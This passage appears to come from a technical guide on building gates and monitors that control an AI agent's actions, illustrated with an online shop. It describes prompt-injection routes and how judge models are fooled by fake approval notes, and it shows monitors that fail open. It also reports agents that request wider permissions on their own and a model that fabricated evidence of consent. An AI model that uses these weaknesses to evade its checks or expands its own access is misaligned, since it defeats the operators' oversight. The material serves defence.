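
The last row shows that the gate cannot enforce even some safety properties. A missed deadline happens at a definite moment, but Schneider explains that stopping the agent cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing.

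Rules about history can also become too complicated to check. Ray proves that if a policy language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever refuse anything. The problem becomes solvable if, among other restrictions, counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed number. Spending caps, quotas and opt-outs fit within those restrictions. An operator who keeps to them can use a program to search for rules that never take effect.

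The gate also has to run at the step where the agent goes wrong. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) studied customer-service policies and found that a check triggered by certain actions is enough only if every possible first mistake is one of those actions. A check on refunds can require that the agent has already verified the customer's identity, but it cannot undo an earlier email in which the agent told an unverified person about the order. In the paper's airline and retail policies, fewer than 5% of requirements concerned the order of steps, compared with 54% in its telecom policy.

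The paper's system, POLICYGUIDE, uses a second model to follow the conversation and supply the agent's next step, while ordinary code tracks the agent's place in the procedure. It is not strictly a gate, because after it intercepts one unauthorised change, it lets further changes through until the customer's next message. An agent that retries the change therefore succeeds. A shop that uses such a guide still needs a gate on the refund itself.

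### A rule with two states

Schneider describes safety properties with *security automata*, small machines that change state as the agent acts and have no move for a forbidden action. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. For the shop, the rule could be "no outside message after reading a customer file", which needs two states.

| State | Agent reads a customer file | Agent sends an outside message | Agent does something else |
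|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read (start) | Allow, and change to "File read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The gate has to store one fact, and the rule is easy to test. But "sends an outside message" has to cover every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. In the shop, they include email, web requests and calls to the courier's tool server. The rule will miss any route left off the inventory.

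The rule also blocks a lot of harmless work. Once the agent has opened a customer's file to check an order, it cannot ask the courier about Saturday delivery or even answer the customer. Since most support work starts with looking something up, the agent could send very little.

One remedy is to go back to the first state when a task ends, which is safe only if the agent no longer retains what it read. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, proves results about a mirror image of the rule, in which the gate removes dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. This works if the gate removes the tools before the first such read, but fails if the gate returns them while the planted instruction is still in the model's context. Starting a fresh session for each task fixes this. Dongol's version has the same drawback as the shop's rule, because an agent that loses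 its payment tool when it opens a bill cannot pay the bill.

### Why information flow needs more than one run

The shop wants to keep customers' data from leaking, and the two-state rule is a crude substitute for that policy. A gate cannot enforce the policy exactly, because leaking is not a property of a single run.

Suppose the agent tells customers whose files mark them as big spenders "We will call you today" and tells everyone else "We will call you this week". Neither message contains a word from the file, but anyone who knows both versions can tell from the message which kind of customer received it. To detect this leak, the gate would have to compare the actual run with the run that would have happened if the file had been different, and it has only the actual run.

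Schneider's first condition rules the policy out because whether information flows from x to y depends on the values y takes in other possible runs. A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that prevents all leaks, as the two-state rule does if it covers every route. But a stricter policy also stops runs that leak nothing, and the strictest stops every run.

*Sensitivity labels* make the substitute less crude. Tether gives each file a label such as Public or Sensitive, and gives the agent's own working memory a label too. In a simplified form, with T for the agent's label, σ(f) for the label of file f, and ⊔ for "the more restrictive of the two", the labels change as follows:

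- reading f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
- writing f: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T
- copying f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)

The agent starts with the least restrictive label. If it reads a sensitive file, everything it writes afterwards is sensitive. If it only copies the file with a command, the copy becomes sensitive, but the agent's label doesn't change because the contents never enter the model's context.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with three commands. The first uploads a harmless status report to an outside site. The second copies a confidential inventory over the report. The third repeats the first character for character. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second because the report's label has changed in between. It would still block the upload if the agent had moved the inventory through several temporary files, since each copy keeps the label.

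Tether assigns labels conservatively. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote only the date. On two benchmarks, this and similar assumptions led Tether to block 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs it could fully trace.

### When a model rewrites the data

Labels work well for copies because copying is simple. A language model can summarise a file, translate it, or mix it with ten other sources, and no program can determine which parts of the answer came from which source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open problem. The cautious solution is to give the model's output all of its inputs' labels, but after an hour's work everything has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the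 same dilemma, in which treating all derived text as untrusted is safer but could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of what less cautious methods miss. In the first, an agent writes a research memo that paraphrases a patient's diagnosis. A search for phrases from the original finds nothing. A system that only tracks which tools the data passed through raises an alarm, but it would also raise one for every ordinary memo based on a web page.

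In the second, a planted search result leads the agent to send its findings to a different destination. The search result influences which tool the agent calls, but its content need not appear in what the agent sends. In the third, the agent saves a confidential forecast to its memory and uses it in a report three days later. By then the labels are gone, unless the system saved them with the forecast.

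Their own tool, NeuroTaint, compares texts by meaning and saves labels with stored data. For the second example, it replaces the suspicious source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would have made the same call. Schneider's monitor lacks this comparison between two runs. NeuroTaint makes the comparison by analysing logs after the event, so the shop can use it to detect a leak but not to prevent one.

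*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies part of this idea before the agent sends a message. Ordinary code lists every private record that may have influenced the agent. A checker receives those records with the message, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact matches. The list can be reliable, but the checker can make mistakes because recognising a paraphrase requires judging meaning.

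A fixed form, such as the one for delivery updates, avoids the problem because the executor can fill it in from the order records without using the model's wording.

### OpenParallax's four tiers

Some rules unavoidably depend on meaning. Ray's example is "never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list". The recipient is easy to check, but no list of words or patterns covers everything that counts as personal data. OpenParallax, which Fokou built to keep an agent's reasoning separate from its actions, handles such cases by passing a request through up to four tiers.

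The first tier has fixed rules about the type of action and the file path. A rule can deny a request, allow it, or send it to a later tier, and a request that matches no rule goes to the second tier. The second tier has two parts that run in parallel. One searches for 37 known danger signs, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. The other is a small classifier model trained on about 16,000 examples to recognise planted instructions. Either part can block the request. If the classifier flags a possible attack with confidence below 0.85, the request goes to the next tier.

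The third tier is a different language model from the one that runs the agent. It receives only the action's type and content, without the conversation, the user's details or the task. It is instructed to treat everything in the request as data. OpenParallax blocks the action if the model's answer doesn't repeat a secret token. By default, this tier handles at most 100 requests a day. The fourth tier is a person, and OpenParallax refuses the request if nobody answers within five minutes.

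Suppose the shop's agent tries to send an email and no fixed rule covers it. The search for danger signs runs as usual. In the default configuration, OpenParallax skips the classifier for emails and six other types of action, because the classifier was trained on hostile text and often mistakes ordinary messages for hostile ones. The email therefore goes to the separate model, which can allow it, block it or pass it to a person.

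ScopeGate refuses a request for a tool that no rule mentions, whereas OpenParallax allows a request that no fixed rule mentions if it passes the later tiers. This makes OpenParallax far more convenient on a personal computer, where nobody can list every legitimate action in advance, but some approvals then depend entirely on a model's judgement.

Fokou groups the classifier with the fixed rules as a deterministic mechanism because its behaviour does not change after installation. But a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same request can still be wrong. An operator can read a fixed rule and work out which requests it will allow, but nobody can work that out by reading a classifier.

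### The case for judgement and the case against relying on it

Without models, the shop would have to either refuse every free-text email or allow them all. Models also catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for. In Fokou's tests, the separate model decided about a quarter of the attack cases, after the fixed rules and the classifier had failed to.

How well a model can judge depends on the information it receives. Ray proves that extra information never worsens the best achievable balance between missed violations and false denials, and that no combination of judges can beat the limit set by the information they share. In one experiment, Ray gave models pairs of actions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half, while a 3-billion-parameter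 model did so in 56.1%, barely better than guessing.

OpenParallax deliberately withholds most of this information from its separate model, so an attacker cannot influence that model by filling the conversation with misleading text. The missing context also let three attacks through in Fokou's tests of the default configuration. One deleted a temporary file, one sent data to a plausible web address, and one printed the program's environment variables, which can contain secrets. Each action would be harmless in some contexts, but the model had no context for judging them. A compromise is to give the model facts that trusted code has recorded, such as "this address came from a customer's email", and leave out the conversation itself.

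False claims in the text a model judges can also make it miss violations. Ray added a short note to that text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, without changing the action itself. For 8 of 11 judges, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Ray used one fixed note at one threshold, so an attacker who adapts the wording might do better. OpenParallax's token would not necessarily reveal the problem, because a misled model can still repeat the token correctly.

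Dongol found a starker case in recorded data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account by telling a model which access code to accept. A single phrase that merely described a correct password got past 43 accounts, which used 36 different codes. Dongol selected these 43 as examples, so they don't show how common the weakness is. A simple fix is to let the model extract the access code from a message but have an ordinary program compare it with the real one. The operator should do the same for the shop's order numbers and bank accounts, and for any other question that a comparison can settle.

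A judge's small error rate adds up over repeated attempts, as a model's does without a gate. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 64%. Lowering the miss rate usually means refusing more legitimate work. When Ray placed a small judge in front of an agent, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the judge stopped 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A less strict judge stopped 12% of calls, but its effect on attacks was small and could have been due to chance.

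The safest place for a judge is after the fixed rules, where it can refuse actions but cannot approve anything the rules forbid. Schneider shows that when several monitors run together, the system enforces all their policies. Adding such a judge therefore cannot weaken the existing rules, and its worst mistake is a false denial. For the shop, a model could check outgoing emails for other customers' details after the fixed rules have checked the recipient. A missed detail would then reach only the customer who wrote in. Refunds need no such judge, because their account and amount are exact values.

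### Questions the gate cannot answer

A command such as `python cleanup.py` identifies the script that will run but not what it will do. Jing's gate therefore needs the script's text, because it could only refuse correctly by luck if it had just the file name. Reading the text helps with simple scripts, but no general method can predict everything a program will do from its text, and a script can fetch further instructions from the internet or behave differently next week. Tether avoids the need for prediction by observing a run and applying the changes from that same run. It cannot observe what happens inside programs it does not trace, such as databases and background services, so it can only refuse actions that involve them.

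It is harder to decide whether a permitted action serves the user. Dongol makes part of this question precise by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An action counts as an attack if the imaginary agent could not have taken it, whatever the untrusted text contained.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice also contains an instruction to pay Mallory 1,000 pounds, the standard detects an attack, because the imaginary agent makes only one payment. But the standard detects nothing if the instruction is to pay Mallory instead of Bob, because an invoice that simply named Mallory as the payee would have had the same effect on the imaginary agent.

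Fixed rules can catch some of these cases. A list of approved payees stops the payment to Mallory if Mallory is not on it, but it does not stop a second payment to an approved supplier. Limiting each invoice to one payment stops that second payment. Neither rule stops payment to a genuine supplier who charges for goods that never arrived, because nothing in the request distinguishes that invoice from an honest one.

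Sistla and colleagues say Tether cannot prevent attacks of this kind, because such attacks break no rule about files, data or connections. For example, the shop's agent might change "30 days" to "90 days" on the returns page, which it is allowed to edit. The file is in the right folder, its label is Public, and no private data leaves the shop. Only a reader who knows the real returns policy would notice the error.

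## Making sure that what runs is what was approved

A gate checks an action some time before the executor carries it out. If the file, its destination, the rules or the state of the system changes in between, the executor can do something the gate never checked. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it arises within an agent's own work, when the agent reads something in one step and acts on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed.

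### A website update on a timeline

Suppose the shop stops letting its agent edit the live website. The agent now saves new pages in a staging folder, and the gate checks each page before the executor publishes it. One of the gate's rules forbids scripts from other sites.

- **10:00** The agent saves a new delivery page and asks to publish it.
- **10:01** The gate reads the page, finds no outside scripts and approves it.
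- **10:04** A sub-agent tidies the page's layout and adds a script from another site.
- **10:05** The executor copies the page to the live website.

The gate's verdict was correct at 10:01, and its log contains a proper approval for the delivery page, but the script is live anyway. The operator can discover the script only by comparing the live page with a record of what the gate checked.

Three other changes could spoil the same update.

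| What changes after 10:01 | What happens at 10:05 | What the approval should record |
|---|---|---|
| The staged file | An unchecked page goes live | A digest of the page |
| The target, because the destination's name now leads to another folder | The right page overwrites the wrong files | The destination's real location |
| The rules, because the operator bans changes to the delivery page | The executor follows a rule that no longer exists | The version of the rules |
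| The live page, because an employee corrects a price on it | The agent's page erases the correction | A digest of the page that the update will replace |

Just before publishing, the executor compares each recorded value with the current one and does not publish if any differ. The agent can then resubmit the update, and the gate checks the new version.

The last row also matters for refunds. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a token that includes a digest of the data behind the decision, and the executor cannot use the token if that data has changed. If an employee refunds the broken mug by hand at 10:03, the order record changes and the agent's approval becomes invalid. The operator has to choose this data carefully, because an approval tied to the whole order database would fail whenever any customer bought anything.

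Little research addresses the gap directly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on it. One of them, *Mind the Gap*, combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that merge a check with the action that depends on it. Together these cut the share of runs containing such a flaw from 12% to 8%. An operator who controls the executor can improve on this modest gain by making the executor repeat the comparison every time.

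### Jing's approval credential

Jing's separation-of-duties design ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run. The gate issues an *approval credential*, a record that lets the executor run one specified action. Jing uses it as follows:

1. The agent puts the file it wants to run in a staging area and describes the action to the gate.
2. If the gate approves, it records a digest of the staged file with the approval.
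3. Before the file runs, the executor computes the digest again and refuses if the two differ.
4. The executor records that it has used the approval, and refuses any later request that presents the same one.

The executor has to make the record in step 4 itself. If a separate clean-up program did it, a crash in that program would leave a used approval looking unused.

In step 3, the file could still change in the brief time between the executor computing the digest and running the file. To prevent this, the executor can first copy the file to a place where the agent cannot write, then check and run the copy.

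Actions that consist of a tool call don't need a file. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) have the gateway store the call when it asks a person for approval, and later execute only the stored call, so the agent can't send a different version. They take the principle partly from European payment rules, which link a payer's approval code to the amount and the payee and invalidate the code if either changes.

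A digest covers only the bytes it was computed from. If an approved script loads a second file, someone can change that file without affecting the script's digest. The operator can compute one digest over the script and everything it loads, or keep the other files where the agent cannot modify them.

### Defects that only testing exposed

Jing's first version computed a digest of the action's description but not of the file, so the executor would accept a different file under a valid approval. A later version let the agent use an approval more than once. Neither fault was visible in the logs, because every verdict looked normal.

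To measure the first repair, Jing compared two versions of the system that differed only in whether the executor checked the file's bytes. With the check, the system blocked 28 of 31 altered actions (90.3%), up from 19 (61.3%) without it. These "altered actions" include forged approval numbers, reused approvals, and approvals presented for a different operation, as well as changed files, so 90.3% is not the block rate for changed files alone.

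The 31 cases also measure whether the system permitted each action, without carrying it out. Jing ran a smaller test in which the actions could run against a decoy file. Two of seven altered actions deleted the decoy before the repair, and none of the seven ran after it.

Making each approval single-use raised the share of blocked replays (attempts to reuse an approval) from 77.8% to 100%. These percentages count only replays, so the total is probably much smaller than 31. For example, seven out of nine is 77.8%. The result is convincing mainly because the cause is clear. The old version did not reliably record that an approval had been used, and the new one does.

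A third defect made the system seem safer to anyone who looked only at the number of blocked attacks. An undefined variable caused an error in two parts of the gate's code, and the gate turned each error into a refusal, so it could no longer handle two kinds of request. Jing's fourth defect concerned the log.

### Authority for the value, the effect and the call

A digest shows that a file is unchanged since approval, but not whether anyone had the authority to choose that file, or to run it now. Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity, published in July 2026, ties these questions to one description of the action. Santos-Grueiro sets out six steps:

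1. **Describe the action in one standard form.** The gate turns the proposal into an *action manifest*. It names the action, the account that will carry it out, the state of the target system and the version of the rules, and includes a number that the gate uses only once.
2. **Check who chose each protected value.** Protected fields are those that affect what happens, such as the tool, the recipient or the file path. A value must come from a trusted source, or from untrusted text by way of a validator that accepts it for that one field.
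3. **Check the effect.** For a patch, a database command or another payload that the target system interprets, a validator works out what the payload would change and authorizes that exact change.
4. **Check the call itself.** An acceptable action may still be one that nobody wants repeated. A separate permission, called an invocation capability, covers whether the action may happen now, how often the agent may retry it and when the permission expires.
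5. **Spend the permission.** A ledger marks the capability as used for this manifest and issues an *execution lease*.
6. **Execute.** The target carries out the action only if it receives the lease.

Suppose a test log lists an error in `delivery.html`. The log is untrusted, but a validator can confirm that this is the path of a real file in the website folder and let the agent edit that file. The agent cannot use the log to choose the tool or as proof of approval, even if the log contains the word "approved". Jing's digest would not make this distinction, since it covers the result of a choice and not its source.

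The manifest also protects against changes in the system. For a patch, the authorized effect includes the repository version it starts from and the old and new contents of each file. If an employee edits the delivery page after approval, the same patch would have a different effect, so the old authorization no longer applies. Editing the action itself after validation also invalidates the authorization, because it changes the manifest's digest.

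Santos-Grueiro tested the design on 400 episodes in which coding agents worked on repositories. No action ran without authority for its fields, its effect and the call. The agents completed the task safely in 231 episodes, or 58%. The other 169 fall into three groups:

- In 73, the gate could not parse the model's output as an action.
- In 61, the gate could parse the action but had no authorization for its effect.
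- In 35, the action was authorized and ran, but did not accomplish the task.

The three groups have different causes, so an operator would respond to each differently. A model better at following the required format could recover many of the 73. Any false denials would be among the 61, but some of those may be correct refusals, and only a case-by-case review could separate them. In the 35, the gate worked as intended and the agent's work was still wrong, as with the website edit that obeys every rule but misstates the returns policy.

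An operator should therefore expect a substantial share of tasks to go unfinished, at least at first. It is less clear how many of these failures the gate causes, because the same agents would have failed some tasks without it. The security result is also limited, because actions ran in only 266 episodes, and zero escapes in 266 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The result also depends on the validators, because if one authorizes a harmful patch, the remaining steps ensure that exactly that patch runs.

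### Two executors and one approval

It is harder to guarantee that an approval is used only once when several programs run at the same time. Suppose two copies of the shop's executor receive the same approval for a 34-dollar refund. Each checks the ledger, finds no record of the approval being used, sends the money, and then records its payment. The customer receives 68 dollars, and the operator can recognize the fault because the ledger shows two payments with the same approval number.

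To prevent this, the ledger must check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step, which ordinary databases can do. The first executor's request then succeeds and the second fails. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested such a ledger on 282 high-risk actions, with eight programs trying to use each approval at once, and no approval was used twice.

They also describe a failure that this step cannot prevent. If the refund succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may ask for the refund again. A gate that tracks only used credentials will issue a new single-use credential for the same refund, and the executor will pay a second time.

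Agents quite often propose an action again when they can't tell whether it succeeded. Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials in which they deliberately left the outcome of an action uncertain, and the agents proposed an equivalent action in 39.8% of them. The rate was highest after a lost confirmation, at 58.0%, and was 46.0% after a timeout. These rates apply when something has gone wrong, so they don't predict how often an agent repeats itself in normal work.

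The repair is to limit the decision and not only the credential. The system by Xu and colleagues, CapLease, keeps one permanent record for each combination of an action and the user's confirmation of it. A repeated request returns the existing record. If the user allowed the action *b* times, the system maintains

effects ≤ executions admitted ≤ executions authorized ≤ *b*.

For the shop's refunds, which no person confirms individually, the record could be tied to the item in the order. The gate would then treat a second request to refund the mug as a repeat of the first, even if it came with a different credential.

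The first inequality holds only if every retry carries the same idempotency key, as ScopeGate also requires, and the payment provider honours that key. When Xu and colleagues used a test service that ignored the key, duplicates appeared even though the ledger was correct. They also built a version that kept all the details on the server and gave the executor only a reference to them. This version prevented repeats equally well, which suggests that the credential's format matters much less than the record behind it.

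*Agenra* marks an approval as used before it calls the tool, and proves that each approval leads to at most one call, even if the tool fails. A failed call therefore uses up the approval. Recording the use after the call would avoid that loss, but if the tool makes a payment and the system crashes before recording it, the payment could be made twice. The proof assumes that calls run one at a time, which the software enforces with a lock. An operator who runs several copies of the executor needs them all to share one ledger.

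### Records that disappear from the ledger

These protections fail if the ledger loses records. Jing's ledger was a text file to which the system added one line for each event. In tests that handled one action at a time, every decision, execution and result was there. Jing then had several programs write to the file simultaneously:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost before the repair | Records lost after the repair |
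|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The tests also left 12 torn lines, which contained only part of a record. The losses produced no error messages. If a lost line recorded the use of an approval, the executor would find no record of that use in the audit log and could accept the approval again.

Jing's repair makes each program take a lock, write the whole record in one operation, and wait until the operating system has saved it to disk. This stopped the losses in all five repetitions at each number of writers. Writing a record took about 4.5 times as long, but this would noticeably slow few agents, since a model usually takes far longer than that to propose its next action.

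Each executor must also hold the lock from when it looks up the approval until it has recorded the use. If the lock covers only the write, both of the shop's executors can find the approval unused and then record their payments one after the other. The ledger would be complete, but the refund would have been made twice.

Jing's software also skipped damaged lines when it read the file, so a damaged record looked the same as one that had never existed. A regular check should count damaged lines and raise an alarm if it finds any. Numbering the records also helps, because a missing number reveals a missing record. Comparing the ledger with the payment provider's statement can also reveal missing records.

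The gate can slow down as the ledger grows. Finding a newly issued credential in a 50,000-line ledger took 164 milliseconds because the software read the file from the beginning. Reading from the end reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 lines within a month or two. An operator should therefore test the gate with a ledger of that size as well as an empty one.

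### Holding an effect until more is known

The designs so far make the executor follow a decision that the gate has already made. *Kairos*, from October 2026, postpones that decision. Its monitor can release an effect, refuse it or hold it. While the monitor holds an effect, the agent continues working as though the effect had happened.

*Kairos* illustrates this with a coding agent that follows a setup guide from the internet. The guide includes a step to install a script that runs automatically whenever the agent saves a version of the project. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block useful work, but this script's source is too doubtful to allow it outright. The monitor therefore puts the script in a private copy of the project. When the agent next saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks that request,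 and the attempt is good evidence for also discarding the script, which was never in the real project.

A monitor that can only allow or stop a script has to decide when the script arrives, before any of this evidence exists. Schneider's limits apply to these monitors. A monitor that can suppress an effect and insert it later can enforce more policies, including some that depend on what the agent does next.

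The monitor works outside the virtual machine that contains the agent, and handles each effect as follows:

1. Fixed rules release an effect if its important values, such as a recipient, come from trusted sources and its destination may receive the data. They refuse anything the operator has expressly forbidden.
2. The monitor holds the rest. File changes go into a private copy, and network requests wait at a proxy while the agent receives a placeholder reply.
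3. Later effects may depend on the held one, so the monitor groups them together.
4. Before anything in the group becomes permanent, a person or a separate language model decides whether to release each held effect. This judge cannot release anything that the fixed rules refused.
5. If the judge refuses, the monitor discards the held changes and tells the agent.

The notice in step 5 is necessary because the monitor can restore the files but not the agent's memory. Without the notice, the shop's agent might tell a customer that a refund was on its way after the monitor had discarded the request.

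On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing prompt injection, *Kairos* reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. Agents completed 85.1% of tasks when no attack was present, about as many as without any defence. A strict version that refused everything the fixed rules could not approve completed only 42.7%, with no measurable improvement in security. The fixed rules alone released 83% of effects in the runs without attacks, so most effects never went to the judge.

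The strict version lacked both the judge and the ability to hold, so the jump from 42.7% to 85.1% does not show how much each contributed. A judge that ruled immediately on every doubtful effect, without holding any, might have produced much of the gain. The benchmark simulates its tools, so the researchers connected the monitor to those simulations and measured the virtual machine's speed separately. The machine added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

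Holding actions can make longer tasks harder to complete, because later steps may need a held action's real result. On a second benchmark with open-ended tasks, agents under attack kept 90% of their usual success rate after continuing past one held action, but 62% after two or more. The judge can also be wrong. When another model repeatedly rewrote the attacks to get past the defence, 8.8% succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document.

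Holding an effect also lengthens the time between check and use. If the monitor holds the new delivery page for an hour, an employee could edit the live page during that time. The executor should therefore compare the live page with its recorded digest when releasing the update, even if it already did so when the agent proposed the update.

### Effects that cannot wait

Whether a monitor can hold an effect depends mostly on whether the agent needs an answer from outside.

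| Effect | Example from the shop | What *Kairos* can do |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | A new delivery page | Keep the change in a private copy |
| Sending a request whose answer the agent doesn't need | A refund | Hold the request and give the agent a placeholder reply |
| Sending a request whose answer the agent needs | Looking up a parcel on the courier's website | Decide before sending |
| Replying to the person who set the task | The agent's final report | Nothing, because it does not hold replies |

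The third row includes requests that seem only to read information. Even a parcel lookup sends the courier's server a web address, which could contain a customer's details, so the gate has to check the request before it leaves the shop. *Kairos* also allows all traffic to the company that runs the model, on the assumption that this company is not working with an attacker.

Some requests belong in both the second and third rows. Booking a courier changes something outside the shop and returns a tracking number that the agent may need for its next email. *Kairos* can hold the booking and supply a placeholder, but it must settle the booking before anything based on the placeholder leaves the system. Its prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time, so it would have to settle the booking before sending the email even if the email didn't use the tracking number.

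*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds effects for longer. It keeps outgoing messages and requests in an outbox until the agent has finished its task, then checks the whole task together. In 45 workflows that led to a forbidden effect, it stopped all 45 in time, while defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14. Checking the whole task catches leaks that develop over several steps, such as a secret that passes from a log into a summary and then into a message. But *Cordon* intercepts calls at the dispatcher, so unlike *Kairos*, it misses a script that opens its own connection.

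Neither system can take back an effect after releasing it. An operator can then only compensate for it, for example by sending a correction or asking a customer to return money. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an action.

The shop can have the executor send refunds once an hour, which gives a manager time to cancel them. Customers would barely notice the delay. Just before each payment, the executor should check that the order is still eligible, the rules have not changed and nobody has already refunded it.

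## Handling refusals, doubtful cases and breakdowns

A gate that *fails closed* refuses an action whenever it encounters an error or cannot decide, and one that *fails open* lets the action through. Fokou gives the usual argument for failing closed, which is that at worst it blocks a legitimate action, whereas failing open may allow a harmful one.

A gate that refuses every request it can't check also blocks legitimate work. If a shop's order records are offline for an afternoon, no customer gets a refund during that time, and anyone who can crash the gate can stop all refunds. Customers complain when they don't get a refund but rarely when they get one they shouldn't have, so nearly all the pressure on an operator is to loosen the gate.

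### What to do when something breaks

| Breakdown | What the system should do | What operators are tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the action | Refuse, and report the missing rule | Treat the lack of a rule as permission |
| The gate cannot read the action | Refuse, and ask for it again in the right format | Guess the missing parts |
| The gate has crashed | Run nothing until it restarts | Send actions straight to the executor |
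| The log is full | Refuse new actions and alert someone | Carry on without records |
| The budget for model-based review has run out | Refuse actions that need a review, or ask a person | Skip the review until tomorrow |

A check can easily fail open by accident. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found that if a tool has no policy, the check judges the call against an empty one. The check also allows the call if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. Two later guards would refuse the call if they received an error, but the check has already turned it into an ordinary "allow". An operator can test for this fault by disconnecting the model and seeing whether a harmless action is still allowed. Passing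 the error on or returning a refusal would fix it.

Missing data is just as dangerous when a rule contains a "not". Suppose the shop allows a refund if the order has not already been refunded. If the refund status is missing, a carelessly written program treats "already refunded" as false and pays. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that keeps errors separate from false answers and allows an action only if every relevant part of the policy runs without error. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules, including the no-error condition.

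A crashed gate should stop the executor automatically. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, warns against running the model's raw action when the gate crashes. It requires every action to pass through the gate before reaching the motors. The shop gets the same protection if its executor accepts only actions with an approval credential, since a crashed gate cannot issue one.

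When the log is full, the system can no longer record that someone has used an approval, so it cannot prevent a second use. Deleting old entries to make room carries the same risk. The shop should instead move old entries to storage the agent cannot write to, and set an alarm that goes off well before the disk fills.

OpenParallax gives its separate model a daily review budget, partly to limit what an attacker can gain by flooding it with requests. Fokou says that once the reviews run out, the system falls back on its earlier tiers and remains safe. But emails skip the classifier by default, so they would then face only the fixed rules and the search for danger signs, unless the program refuses emails that cannot get a review. An operator can check whether it does by setting the budget to zero on a test machine and proposing an email. Giving each task its own budget keeps one flood of requests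 from using up the reviews for every task.

### Jing's fault-injection tests

*Fault injection* means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Jing ran 32 such cases, with missing or corrupted policies, a ledger the system could not write to, unreadable or malformed requests, and missing files. The system failed closed in 87.5% of them, or 28 of the 32. An operator should treat the other four as faults to repair rather than accept the result as a good score.

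After a change to the code, the measured rate fell to 81.2% (26 of 32), although the gate had not become less safe. The new code wrote its data by a different path, so one of the injected faults silently stopped taking effect. In the affected cases nothing was broken, so there was nothing for the gate to refuse. When Jing extended the fault to cover the new path, the rate returned to 87.5%.

This mistake was fairly harmless because it made the system look worse, which prompted an investigation. A mistake that makes the system look better is easier to miss. If the gate refuses every request because of an unrelated bug, it passes every fault test, much as Jing's undefined variable once made the gate look stricter. Each test should confirm that the fault is present, for example by trying to write to the ledger directly. It should also send the same request with the fault removed and check that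 the gate allows it.

### When a person decides

Suppose the shop changes its rules so that refunds between 100 and 200 dollars need a manager's approval. The gate then first returns "ask" for a 140-dollar refund, and the manager's answer changes the verdict to "allow" or "refuse". The agent must not be able to write or alter that answer.

The shop has to name the people who may approve requests and recognise them by a login that no agent can use. OpenParallax sends each request to every connected channel, including the command line, the web page and messaging apps, and accepts the first reply. This is convenient, but the approval is only as secure as the weakest channel. If the agent can post in a messaging app under the user's account, it may be able to approve its own request.

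The answer must also apply to one particular action. Like an approval credential, a confirmation in LEANGUARD works once and only for the exact action. It also covers the details the person saw, and the person can revoke it before the action runs. In the experiments, however, a model replaced the confirmation screen and inferred from the conversation whether the customer had agreed. Sankar and colleagues found that it sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent. Having the customer press a button avoids this problem.

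An unanswered request has to count as refused, because otherwise an agent could get anything approved by asking when no one was available to answer. Jing's system denies an unanswered request after a fixed time. It logs the denial without naming anyone, because a refusal under the manager's name would suggest that the manager had considered the request.

A gate does not constrain an agent that can approve its own requests, and agents do ask for more access. When Jing had an agent attempt an operation that the sandbox denied, the agent requested wider permissions on its own initiative. The request failed only because there was no channel through which anyone could grant it. Having a second agent approve requests is little better, because the instruction that misled the first may also mislead the second. Two agents that can approve each other's requests can together do whatever either one proposes.

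### Tired and persuadable approvers

People approve too readily when a system asks too often. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents; 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The sample is small, but other evidence supports the finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by switching off prompts that would otherwise have appeared hundreds of times a session.

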